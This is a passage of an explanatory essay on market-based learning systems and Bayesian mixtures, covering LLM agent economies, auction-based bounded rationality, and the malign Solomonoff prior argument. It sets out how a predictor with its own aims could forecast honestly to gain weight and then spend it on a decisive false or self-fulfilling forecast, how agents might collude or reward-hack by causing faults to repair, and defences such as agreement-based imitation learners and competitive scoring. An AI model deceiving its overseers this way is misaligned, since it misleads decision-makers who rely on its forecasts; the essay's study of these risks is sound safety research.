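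*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) describes a later version in which each agent consists of a condition, one action, a bid and its wealth. An agent whose wealth exceeds 1,000 may create children. Earlier versions charged a small tax and removed agents that ran out of money. Wealth in this economy mainly helps an agent survive and produce offspring. An agent with twice the money doesn't have twice the influence on the next action, because the highest bid wins.

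In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum tested the machine on block-stacking problems. It had to discover that the goal was to copy a given stack, and then plan moves as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where reaching one piece means first moving others out of the way. Baum reported in 1996 that these problems were far more complex than any block-stacking problems a learning program had attempted before. By 1999 the machine had learned to solve arbitrary problems of this kind efficiently when given rewards for partial progress and some simple features describing the blocks.

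The bids act as prices, but they are estimates of future reward instead of probability. An agent that bids too much loses money on average and goes bankrupt. If the winning agent bids too little, a newcomer can bid slightly more and still make a profit. According to Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, Chang and colleagues later proved that a version with second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, has an equilibrium that produces the best overall policy.

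### An economy of language models

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. All the agents use the same unchanged model, but each has its own instructions on when to act and what to do. Agents pay rent, and the system deletes those that go bankrupt. It creates new agents by varying the instructions of the richest agents or correcting those of failed ones. It fixes each new agent's bid slightly above the highest competing bid in its first auction, so the agent gets at least one trial. Qi and colleagues also tried adjustable bids, but fixed bids worked best. Baum had found that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles.

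An agent that makes fixed bids can go bankrupt even when the odds favour it, a danger that a Kelly bettor avoids by staking less after each loss. Suppose an agent starts with 5 units, pays 1 each turn, and receives 2 with a probability of 0.6 and nothing otherwise. It gains 0.2 a turn on average, but it has a 13 per cent chance of eventually going bankrupt. A fixed-bid economy will therefore lose some useful agents to bad luck, and the size of the starting grant determines how many.

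A population of agents limited to short outputs and separate roles initially solved 15.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. After training, its best run reached 57.0 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single unrestricted agent using the same model. The average across runs was only 43.9 per cent, so the population did not reliably beat the single agent on this test.

The results were better on questions about company accounts, where each agent could use only one tool. Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered.

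| Version | Average correct | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without new agents based on successful ones | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without new agents based on failed ones | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auction made the smallest difference. Most of the improvement seems to have come from creating new agents, which has no counterpart in Bayes' rule.

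### Hypotheses that promise a reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses an auction to define what it means for an agent with limited computing power to learn to choose well. In each round, the agent chooses from a set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis recommends an option, promises a reward for it, and bids the promised amount or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller.

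The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts its bid as an estimate of the coming reward. The winner pays its bid to the system and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance, so the winner's wealth changes by

allowance + reward − bid

while the others simply receive their allowances. Unlike a good predictor in a betting pool, a hypothesis that keeps its promises exactly doesn't get richer by winning. Its wealth serves as a deposit against future promises, and any amount above 1 adds nothing to its bids.

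A hypothesis can't bid more than its wealth, which stops one that makes false promises from controlling the agent indefinitely. Suppose one hypothesis recommends an option that always yields 0.5, and promises 0.5. A second recommends an option that always yields 0.3, but promises 0.9. If the second hypothesis could bid 0.9 regardless of its wealth, it would win every round and the agent would receive 0.3 forever.

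The allowances let hypotheses that have run out of money compete again. Without them, a good hypothesis could go broke on an early run of bad luck and never recover, because a hypothesis without money can't win and the agent never sees what its advice would have earned. Bayesian updating doesn't need this safeguard when every predictor can be scored in every round.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of an allowance that works. In round *n*, hypothesis *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²). Suppose the safe hypothesis is number 1, the boastful one is number 2, both start with zero wealth, and the safe one wins the opening tie. The boastful hypothesis first saves enough to outbid the safe one in round 5. It pays everything it has, gets back 0.3, and then must save another 0.2 from its shrinking allowance. It wins again in rounds 11, 24 and 53, with each wait about 2.2 times as long as the one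 before. In the first million rounds it controls the agent only 16 times, and the agent loses a total of 3.2 units of reward as a result.

The allowances must meet two requirements. Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total over time, so that the agent keeps testing it as long as it keeps predicting higher rewards than the others. But the average allowance per round, summed over all hypotheses, must approach zero. Wealth never becomes negative, so the hypotheses can't have paid more in bids than they received in rewards and allowances. The agent's total estimates therefore can't exceed its total rewards by more than the total allowance. With the example above and infinitely many hypotheses, that total is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 per round.

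Easley and colleagues used shrinking grants with a finite total, which was enough because evidence about the losing models kept arriving regardless of the grants. Here the money also pays for the evidence, so the tests would eventually stop if the total were finite.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent boundedly rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and the hypothesis's total shortfall in those tests must grow without limit. They prove that the auction produces such an agent. If one option offers a guaranteed reward that the agent can compute efficiently, the agent learns to get at least that much on average. The agent needs slightly more computing power than its hypotheses, because otherwise a hypothesis could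 compute the agent's choice, always recommend a different option with a promised reward of 1, and never be tested.

The theory can also handle problems that refer to the agent itself. Suppose one option pays 0.5 and another pays 1 only if the agent's program would choose the first. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its choice in advance and then have a reason to make the other one, which is a contradiction. The auction agent learns to take the 0.5 because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it.

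The theory is less definite about games. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They can also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee alone, so the criterion does not predict cooperation.

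### Dividing the world into goods

In the Hayek machine, an agent must buy control of the entire situation even if it can improve only one part. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a "wide" market, in which agents buy separate goods, change them and sell the results. Many agents can then work at the same time, and each needs to value only the goods it uses. But prices that balance supply and demand for many goods can be too hard to compute, and it is unclear how to assign ownership of things that agents can observe only in part. Trying out large numbers of simple agents is also less efficient than training a neural network with gradients.

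Pallavi Sudhir later used such an economy to derive the rewards of its parts. Suppose consumers value an extra loaf at 3, a baker makes four loaves from a unit of flour, and a miller makes half a unit of flour from a unit of wheat. An extra unit of flour is then worth 4 × 3 = 12, and an extra unit of wheat is worth 0.5 × 12 = 6. Working backwards in this way gives a price for what each part produces, even if no consumer buys from it directly.

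These prices can also determine how goods are divided among buyers. Suppose the miller sells half the flour to the baker, who values another unit at 12, and half to a pasta maker, who values it at 11. Pallavi Sudhir's rule multiplies each buyer's share by *e* raised to a small constant times that buyer's price, then rescales the shares to add up to one. With a constant of 0.1, the baker's share rises to 52.5 per cent. The rule has the same form as Bayes' rule, with revenue in place of a log probability. As the baker receives more flour, extra bread becomes less valuable, and the shares stop changing when both buyers value another unit equally.

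The analogy is looser than the identity for betting pools. The model's agents have no budgets, and the shares describe where goods go rather than how much money each agent has. Pallavi Sudhir also assumed the updating rule instead of deriving it from the agents' interests. Prices can turn a reward for the whole system into rewards for its parts, but the model takes the consumers' preferences as given.

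### Agents made of bargaining parts

The AI researcher Richard Ngo starts from parts that disagree about goals. In economics, a standard way to combine several people's goals is to maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every slice of cake equally. If Alice's weight is higher, she gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, any division is as good as any other, including one that leaves Alice or Bob with nothing.

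One reply was that Alice and Bob should be happy to agree in advance that the cake goes to whichever turns out to be cheaper to supply, since each would get more on average. Ngo answered that both would then have a reason to misreport the costs, and that the loser would have a reason to break the agreement. In coalitional agency, which Ngo proposed in 2025, the parts instead bargain over a decision procedure and choose one that gives each an incentive to be honest.

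Ngo suggests combining a prediction market to produce forecasts, an auction like that of Oesterheld and colleagues to choose actions, and a vote to settle what to value. Forecasts and actions need different mechanisms because a part of the system can profit from predicting one step of a plan, but carrying out the plan requires control of every step. Values need a vote because no later observation shows which of them were right.

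Ngo presents this as a sketch and does not prove that bargaining would lead to such a system. Another critic argued that if the parts bargained efficiently, they would end up with a weighted average of utilities, because any other arrangement would leave some possible gain unused. That argument holds only if the parts can foresee their choices and trust one another, which Ngo doubts.

### Can a rich part choose what it is paid for?

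In a betting pool on a coin flip, the bettors' wealth affects the price of a bet on heads but not the chance that the coin lands heads. In a learning system built as an internal market, a part that controls the system's actions can change the situations that determine later payments. A rich part with this control might create the kind of work it is paid for, or take work away from competing parts.

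Property rights can make an agent pay for some of the damage it causes. Suppose an agent in the Hayek machine buys control for 9, takes an action that earns 2, and leaves behind a situation for which the next agent will pay only 5. The first agent loses 2. This works only for damage that reduces later rewards, because agents don't lower their bids for harm that the reward leaves out.

Qi and colleagues added an agent with access to every tool to their economy of specialists, to see whether it would take over. Its descendants multiplied briefly, then all but one agent of its kind died out, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues also show that an agent that consistently bids more than it earns must eventually go bankrupt. Colluding agents can last longer by supporting one another, and they may become a monopoly if the group as a whole doesn't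 lose money to outsiders.

In the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, a hypothesis that gives up reward now to shape later choices must pay for the shortfall immediately. If its plan succeeds, rivals that give the same advice can promise more and take the later profits. This discourages long schemes but doesn't rule them out. The theory requires only the best reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds, so an agent can meet this standard while its actions steadily worsen its future options.

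None of these replies helps if the designer rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a designer pays 10 for every fault an agent repairs, and an agent learns to cause faults and then repair them. Other agents could learn the same trick and bid up the price of a turn until almost no profit was left. The faults would continue, because competition changes who receives the money, not which actions earn it. A forecasting market faces a version of this problem if a trader can influence the events it bets on, since the trader may then profit by giving up some accuracy now for more influence later.

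## A predictor with aims of its own

A fixed hypothesis can't trade accuracy for influence, because a formula determines its forecasts. But a predictor might contain an agent that wants its forecasts to change what people do, for example to lead a company to approve a project or a government to go to war. Bayes' rule doesn't account for motives, but it still limits how often such a predictor can be wrong without losing its weight.

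### What a false forecast costs

Suppose a manipulator has 1,000 times the weight of an honest rival in the same mixture. This ratio doesn't change while the two make the same forecasts. The manipulator then starts falsely giving a probability of 0.09 to outcomes that the rival puts at 0.9. Each time one of these outcomes happens, the ratio falls by a factor of ten, so after three of them the two have equal weight.

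| Falsehoods exposed so far | Manipulator's weight relative to the rival's | Mixture's next forecast, where the rival says 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.826 |

If the rival's 0.9 is correct, the outcome favours the manipulator one time in ten, and the ratio then rises by a factor of 9.1. On average, a false forecast reduces the manipulator's lead by 1.85 log units, so a lead of 6.91 lasts for between three and four of them. To regain the lead, the manipulator has to forecast better than the rival, because honest forecasts that only match the rival's leave the ratio unchanged. If it knows that some events have a 95 per cent chance and the rival gives them 90, it gains an average of 0.017 log units a round and needs about 138 rounds to make up for one false forecast that turned out wrong.

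Small distortions lose the manipulator much less weight, since the loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose a town cancels its outdoor market whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50 per cent. On days when the true chance is 48 per cent, the manipulator reports 51. It loses an average of 0.0018 log units a day, and the town cancels the market as long as the manipulator holds at least two thirds of the weight. If it starts with a thousand-to-one lead, it can keep this up for about 3,450 such days.

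The mixture's total log loss still can't exceed that of a predictor with starting weight *w* by more than ln(1/*w*). The honest rival starts with a weight of 1/1,001, so the limit on the excess is 6.91, however the manipulator times its falsehoods. After the three exposed falsehoods the excess is already 6.22, so all later ones together can add at most 0.69. Dividing the manipulator's weight among a thousand manipulators wouldn't raise the limit.

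### What the limit leaves open

Log loss depends only on the probability given to what happened. Forecasting 0.09 instead of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss whether the subject is the weather or a war. A manipulator can therefore forecast honestly for years and then use up its weight to influence one decision. In the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one person relied on the limit on total error to keep a mixture of programs well behaved, and another replied that a predictor with goals can wait as long as it wants before making the false forecast that serves them. Both are right about the mathematics. The limit holds, but the first false forecast in the table moved the mixture's forecast from about 0.9 to 0.091, and exposing the manipulator afterwards doesn't help if nobody can reverse the decision.

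Some false forecasts are never exposed. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit whose patients of a certain type have a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. The unit asks a forecaster for both numbers before deciding whether to give the extra care. If the forecaster says 90 per cent without it and 95 per cent with it, the unit withholds the care and never tests the second number. The first number is correct, so the forecaster loses no weight to an honest rival.

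A forecaster who cares only about getting a low log loss has a reason to do the same. An honest forecast loses 0.33 on average when 90 per cent of patients die and 0.50 when 20 per cent die, because the second result is harder to predict, so the forecaster does better if the unit withholds care. Hudson builds on Othman and Sandholm's 2010 proof that, with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets a decision-maker reliably choose the action they prefer.

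A forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose the unit asks for only one number, the patient's chance of dying, and gives extra care if it is above 70 per cent. No forecast is correct, since any forecast above 70 per cent leads to a 20 per cent death rate and any other leads to a 90 per cent death rate. A forecast of exactly 70 per cent has the lowest expected log loss, but it leads to the higher death rate because the patient gets no extra care.

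In other cases a forecast makes itself true. Suppose a manipulator with nearly all the weight pushes the mixture's forecast that a sound bank will fail to 90 per cent, and depositors respond by withdrawing their money until it does. If a rival gave failure a probability of 5 per cent, the rival's weight relative to the manipulator's falls by a factor of 18. A rival who foresaw the panic would also have said 90 per cent, and no weight would move between them. The manipulator loses no weight in either case.

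### Would it stake like a Kelly bettor?

A mixture treats every forecast as a Kelly bettor's stake, but a predictor with aims of its own can choose a forecast that differs from its beliefs. A Kelly bettor reports its beliefs because it wants the highest expected logarithm of its weight. In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, Abram Demski points out that few agents would value influence this way. A small change in weight often doesn't affect a group's decision, but at certain tipping points it changes the decision completely. A selfish agent would ignore bets that can't reach a tipping point, and would seek or avoid the ones that can.

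Suppose a manipulator has 40 per cent of the weight and needs more than half at the next decision. One toss of a fair coin comes first, and the rest of the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the manipulator also reports 0.5, it keeps 40 per cent and is sure to fail. If it reports 0.76, it will have just over 50 per cent after heads and 24 per cent after tails. This lowers its expected log weight, which a Kelly bettor would never accept, but it raises the chance of controlling the decision from zero to a half. A manipulator that already has 90 per cent might instead copy the mixture's forecasts, which keeps its weight fixed.

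Selection is one reason to expect Kelly betting anyway. Predictors that gamble usually lose their weight, so after thousands of rounds most of the weight belongs to predictors that have reported something close to the best available beliefs, whatever their aims. A predictor that doesn't know when its opportunity will come also has good reason to maximise growth until then, given Breiman's results on reaching a target fortune quickly. But neither point implies that it will keep reporting honestly when the opportunity arrives.

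Demski's justification comes from Critch's theorem, in which Bayes' rule updates the weights of people who share an AI under an efficient joint policy. Demski calls the resulting bets altruistic, because each person accepts them for the sake of the joint policy and might do better individually by betting differently. A manipulator that hasn't agreed to a joint policy has no such reason to accept them. The wishes of Critch's coalition members also count in every decision without any loss of weight, whereas the manipulator can influence a decision only through its forecasts. It therefore risks losing weight whenever it distorts a forecast that somebody will check.

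### Programs that contain agents

So far we have assumed that the manipulator has its weight from the start. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that manipulators could come to dominate a mixture even if nobody designed it to include them. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument more fully.

The Solomonoff prior is an idealised mixture of all computer programs that output strings of symbols. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, but running time has no effect on it. A program a few hundred bits long can therefore have a large weight even if it simulates a universe for billions of years before it outputs anything.

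Suppose someone uses this mixture to predict what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and the room. Another might simulate our whole universe from the beginning and locate the keyboard in it. This second program could well be shorter, since the universe's initial conditions may be simpler to describe than one room. A third might simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what the person types. Xu compares this with an invented programming language in which programmers have to repeat every character ten times, except in quoted text. The shortest way to write almost any program in that language is to quote an ordinary Python program and add a command to run it. Similarly, the shortest program for our observations might simulate another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

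The inhabitants of that other universe matter because they may have goals. Simple laws can produce life, and intelligent life may spread until it controls much of its universe. If its scientists discover that their physics has a very short description, they can infer that what happens there has weight in the Solomonoff prior. They can then work out where a short program would be likely to read its output, and control what happens in those places. There they would send accurate predictions of worlds where somebody relies on the prior, then send a false prediction when an important decision came up.

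Xu estimates that Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, takes between 6 and 96 bytes to program, depending on the language. With a starting pattern and a rule for reading a cell, the total might be 16 bytes, and Xu suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 for a universe with agents. The observations that identify an important decision made with this prior might contain a million bytes, so a program that fits them seems to have plenty of room for such a universe. The weight of the agents' program relative to the best honest one still depends on the difference in their lengths, because each extra byte divides a program's weight by 256, and these estimates don't give that difference.

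The agents also have an advantage because they can choose where to bet. An honest program that simulates our universe has to specify one sensor among all the places it could read from. The agents can ignore every place where a false prediction would gain them nothing. Xu guesses that they need to consider only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and one decision in a thousand. They can then stake between a billion and a trillion times as much on each remaining case, which would offset the losses from nine to twelve exposed falsehoods of the kind in the table.

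### Objections, replies and changes of mind

A deceptive predictor's program might be longer than an honest one's if it needed extra instructions about when to lie. Xu argues that it needs none, because the program specifies only a universe and a place to read from, and the agents who evolve there devise the strategy themselves. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the researcher Michael Cohen gave another reason to expect the honest program to be shorter. To deceive well, a program must first compute the true answer, so the part that does this should work as a shorter, honest program on its own. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

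Manipulators with different goals might also cancel one another out. Xu doubts this, because weight falls so steeply with length that the simplest universe with manipulators who care about a given decision may outweigh all the others. Manipulators in a hundred equally simple universes could each interfere with a probability of 1 per cent, so that each gets the whole prize one time in a hundred. They might even reach a bargain without communicating, if each worked out what the others would accept. This requires a great deal of agreement among strangers and is one of the more speculative parts of the argument.

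Computation is a more serious difficulty. The agents have to use computing resources to simulate other worlds, although Xu notes that they could spread this computation over many targets. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a deeper problem. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so agents inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but that would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow. If the substitute did include the agents' own program, their simulation would have to contain a copy of itself, which would always lag behind. By the time the agents found the point where somebody reads their output, that point would be in their own past.

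One commenter replied that control doesn't require an exact simulation, since an expert on a government panel can guess which signals of trustworthiness the officials will look for without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answered that approximations aren't always harmless. In fluid dynamics, for instance, leaving out a tiny viscosity removes the thin layer of air around a wing and gives qualitatively wrong results. The argument still lacks a worked-out model of what the agents could know.

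A prior that penalises running time would reduce the problem, since the agents' universe has to run for a long time before it predicts anything. Xu thinks such a prior might not remove the problem, because a universe with very fast agents could still do well. Xu also cites Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program can still find and run another program that wastes time on other aims.

Wyeth now partly accepts Christiano's argument, after conversations at a conference. Wyeth used to reject it altogether, on the grounds that if our best available reasoning leads to the conclusion that we may be in a simulation whose owners will interfere, we should take that possibility seriously too, and it isn't an attack. The Solomonoff prior doesn't include the assumption that the predictions are made by a computer inside the world being predicted. Under the prior, the data could as easily come from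 inside a star. A program in which agents deliberately target decision-makers therefore gains weight by explaining why the data come from a decision-maker's sensor, which we already know and don't need to explain.

Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work in practice. For it to work, the other universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early, have enormous computing power and contain agents who care about worlds they can never visit, and our world has to be simple enough for them to simulate. A program that bets on interference also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without any. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, argues that the agents could keep starting new simulations that match everything seen so far. Wyeth replies that each simulation has to specify its moment of interference, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. A predictor should eventually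 learn that nobody is going to interfere, though this could take many years.

In the 2021 discussion, the AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy suggested that if manipulators outweighed the truth by a large factor, we would probably be living in one of their simulations and have worse things to worry about. Kosoy withdrew this suggestion for much the same reason that later changed Wyeth's mind. In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy argues that the problem goes beyond the Solomonoff prior and could affect any powerful predictor that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to explain, and can reason about which civilisations are likely to exist.

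David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, restates the argument without any programs. A truthful oracle has to advise humanity on whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give up territory. It reasons that simulations of such moments take few resources to run and so outnumber real ones, and that whoever runs them probably prefers the aliens' values. It therefore predicts that people will regret fighting. The oracle has to explain only its own inputs, and for all it knows, a farmer in the disputed territory may not exist. It can therefore dismiss the farmer's objection that nobody would simulate a farmer's life in such detail just to mislead an oracle.

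Matolcsi blames the question the humans asked, because they wanted a good decision but asked for a probability. A decision matters far more in the real world than in a simulation that takes little compute to run. If the oracle is 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, but the decision matters a million times more if it isn't, the real world should get about 1,000 times as much weight as the simulation. A commenter on *Formal inner alignment prospectus* similarly concludes that manipulators of this kind are a sign that the designers haven't correctly specified what they want. Weighting by importance removes the agents' main advantage in Matolcsi's story, but it requires someone to tell the oracle what is important.

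### Acting only where the predictors agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) take a different approach in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where having a large weight gives a manipulator little power. Their learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would, in a world that never restarts, so a single mistake can change everything that follows. The learner's predictors are models of the demonstrator.

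In each round the learner lists the heaviest models. A model makes the list if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones. The learner then picks each action with the lowest probability that any listed model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to choose.

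Suppose the honest rival assigns probability 0.9 to the demonstrator choosing action A and 0.1 to B, while the manipulator assigns 0.09 and 0.91. If both are on the list, the learner chooses A with probability 0.09 and B with 0.1, and asks with probability 0.81. The demonstrator chooses B 10 per cent of the time when asked, so B happens 18 per cent of the time overall, compared with 10 per cent if the demonstrator always chose and 91 per cent if the learner followed the ordinary mixture. The manipulator's thousandfold greater weight doesn't change this result as long as α is small enough to keep the rival on the list. The disagreement also makes the learner ask more often, and the demonstrator's answers will expose the manipulator.

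Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its starting weight. They also prove that the learner asks for help less and less often, and that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the learner. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible models, the learner asked for help with around 490 of some 12,000 requests for restaurant recommendations, averaged over 20 runs. No simulated clients left, though they would have if their recommendations had clearly stopped matching their tastes.

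The theoretical limits are much weaker than this result. They require the true model to be in the mixture and the designer to choose α well without knowing *w*. The limit on questions applies to the sum of the cubes of the learner's probabilities of asking, and it grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/*w*. With two actions, a *w* of 0.001 and an α of 0.00001, it is about 5 × 10¹⁹, while the corresponding limit on an ordinary mixture's extra log loss is 6.91.

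Christiano pointed out that some of this gap is unavoidable. Suppose one of *N* equally weighted models is correct and each of the others deviates at a different moment. An ordinary mixture can outvote a single dissenter, but a learner that requires agreement has to ask the demonstrator at every deviation, so the number of questions grows as 1/*w* instead of ln(1/*w*). Christiano thought that an honest model might well need 100 more bits than a deceptive one, which could mean 2¹⁰⁰ questions. Cohen expected far fewer, partly because manipulators have no selfish reason to spread out their falsehoods. Spreading them out exhausts the demonstrator's patience, which helps the other manipulators but not the one already caught. Christiano replied that a competent manipulator would avoid moments when others were likely to trigger a question.

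Kosoy proposed a rule that needs fewer questions when the demonstrator never acts at random and has two options. Suppose the manipulators' combined starting weight is at most ε and the true model's is at least δ. The learner discards every model that starts below δ. It then acts without a question when the surviving models all agree, or when one option leads the other by more than ε, because the manipulators can't be responsible for a lead that large. While the total surviving weight is well above ε, each question eliminates about half of it. After that, about ε/δ models remain, and each question eliminates at least one. If ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.0001, the learner asks around 20 questions.

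Christiano accepted that this settles the number of questions for such demonstrators, but thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Practical learning algorithms also tend to run one model at a time, so comparing many would take a lot of compute. And if many systems used such a rule, they might all stop and request help at once.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Asking a demonstrator doesn't help with forecasts about actions that nobody takes. For these, Hudson has at least two forecasters compete, and gives each its own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters and log loss, this difference equals the change in the logarithm of their wealth ratio in a betting pool. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable outcome, because doing so makes the rival's task easier by the same amount.

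In the intensive care example, the unit could take the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option, then choose the option with the better forecast. If one forecaster says that 95 per cent of patients would die with extra care and the other says 20, which is the true figure, the unit gives the care and the first forecaster loses an average of 1.91 log units to the second. If both say 95, either could gain 1.91 log units on average by switching to 20. Hudson proves that under this scoring and decision rule, honest forecasts are an equilibrium and the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Hudson also reports that training models on such a competitive score in a simple simulated environment made them more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned.

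Forecasts about the options not taken can still be somewhat wrong, because nobody tests them. They can't be wildly wrong in equilibrium, since a rival could then profit by making a misjudged option look attractive enough for the decision-maker to choose it. The decision-maker could remove the remaining error by always choosing an option on which the forecasters disagree, but if the forecasts are even slightly noisy, this amounts to choosing at random.

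The proof assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. A manipulator that wants the unit to withhold care could say that only 10 per cent of patients would die without it. The unit would believe this number because it is the more favourable one, whoever gave it, and the manipulator would lose 1.76 log units on average. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts also works when there are exactly two forecasters, and averaging would defeat this falsehood if it were the only one. But the manipulator could also say that 95 per cent would die with care. The averages would then be 50 per cent without care and 57.5 per cent with it, so the unit would withhold care. Nobody would test the second claim, so the manipulator would still lose only 1.76 log units on average. If both forecasters want the unit to withhold care, they can both say that 95 per cent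 would die with it without either losing anything to the other.

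## Do components of trained networks compete in this way?

A neural network's parts have no budgets, and its training doesn't apply Bayes' rule to them. Training usually adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by gradient descent. Each step changes every parameter in proportion to how much a small increase in it would reduce the loss. The easiest case to compare with a betting pool is a mixture of fixed predictors whose weights are learned by gradient descent.

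### Gradient descent on the weights of a mixture

Give each predictor an adjustable score. Its weight is *e* raised to that score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the predictors, a formula known as a softmax. If predictor *i* gave the outcome a probability of *p*ᵢ, Bayes' rule adds ln *p*ᵢ to its score. A gradient step on the mixture's log loss instead adds

step size × *w*ᵢ × (*p*ᵢ ÷ price − 1)

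where the price is the mixture's probability for the outcome. A Kelly bettor with wealth *w*ᵢ ends the round with *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ ÷ price, so the score moves in proportion to the bettor's profit. The table shows one step of size 1 for the three predictors from the earlier coin example, after heads.

| Probability given to heads | Weight before | Bettor's profit | Weight after gradient step | Weight after Bayes' rule |
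|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 0.564 | 0.678 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.046 | 0.271 | 0.254 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.132 | 0.165 | 0.068 |

Under Bayes' rule, a predictor with little wealth gains on its rivals at the same relative rate as a wealthy one with the same forecasts. Under gradient descent it gains much more slowly, because it makes little profit when its wealth is small, however good its forecasts are.

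In the 0.6 coin example, suppose the correct predictor starts with a thousandth of the weight and its rival assigns each side a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule raises the log of the ratio of the correct predictor's weight to its rival's by an average of 0.0201 per toss. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 at first raises it by an average of only 0.00008 per toss. The table uses these average changes and leaves out random variation in the tosses.

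| Correct predictor's starting weight | Tosses to reach half under Bayes' rule | Tosses to reach half under gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 221 |
| 1% | 228 | 1,440 |
| 0.1% | 343 | 12,800 |
| 0.0001% | 686 | 12.5 million |

A larger step size would shorten every wait in the last column by the same factor. But the wait would still grow roughly in proportion to the reciprocal of the starting weight, whereas under Bayes' rule it grows only with the logarithm of that reciprocal.

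Gradient descent also reduces the weight of losing predictors more slowly, since a predictor with little weight has little left to lose. Suppose two predictors give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and start with equal weight. The coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time for 10,000 tosses, then 40 per cent of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the second predictor needs about 10,000 more tosses to regain equal weight. Under gradient descent, again using average changes, it still has 1.3 per cent of the weight when the coin changes and regains equal weight after about 280 more tosses.

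The two rules can settle on different forecasts. With a fair coin and predictors at 0.3 and 0.6, Bayes' rule gives all the weight to the predictor at 0.6. Gradient descent gives it two thirds, which makes the mixture's forecast 0.5. At that price, the predictor at 0.6 gains 20 per cent on heads and loses 20 per cent on tails, while the predictor at 0.3 loses 40 per cent on heads and gains 40 per cent on tails. Both average profits are zero, so gradient descent leaves the scores unchanged on average. Bayes' rule favours the predictor at 0.6 because the predictor at 0.3 loses *log* wealth faster on average.

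Gradient descent increases a predictor's weight when doing so would improve the mixture, whereas Bayes' rule updates the weight based on how well the predictor's own forecasts did. A network trained by gradient descent can therefore keep a part that forecasts badly by itself if that part corrects the errors of the others.

### The replicator equation

Biologists have a formula that covers both kinds of competition. The replicator equation describes how natural selection changes the make-up of a population:

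new share of a type = old share × fitness of the type ÷ average fitness

Fitness is the average number of descendants. If half the population has three descendants each and the other half has one each, the average is two and the shares become 75 and 25 per cent.

Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matches the replicator equation term by term with Bayes' rule. A type's share corresponds to a predictor's weight, its fitness to the probability the predictor gave to the outcome, and the average fitness to the mixture's probability. Shalizi had independently found the same match, which led to the convergence results for mixtures in which every hypothesis is wrong.

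Bayes' rule is a special case because the probability a predictor gives an outcome doesn't depend on the other predictors' weights. In a population, fitness often depends on the population's makeup. For example, a predator may do well while rare and go hungry once it is common. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, points out that one can still write such a process as Bayesian updating, but only with a likelihood that changes with the whole population.

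Akyıldız also adds mutation, which turns some of each type's descendants into other types. The result is the forecast of a Bayesian who thinks the right hypothesis may change from one round to the next. If mutation is equal between all types, this is Herbster and Warmuth's taxed betting pool. Akyıldız argues that this kind of evolution tracks the current environment rather than learning from its whole history, because such a forecaster usually forgets old evidence exponentially fast.

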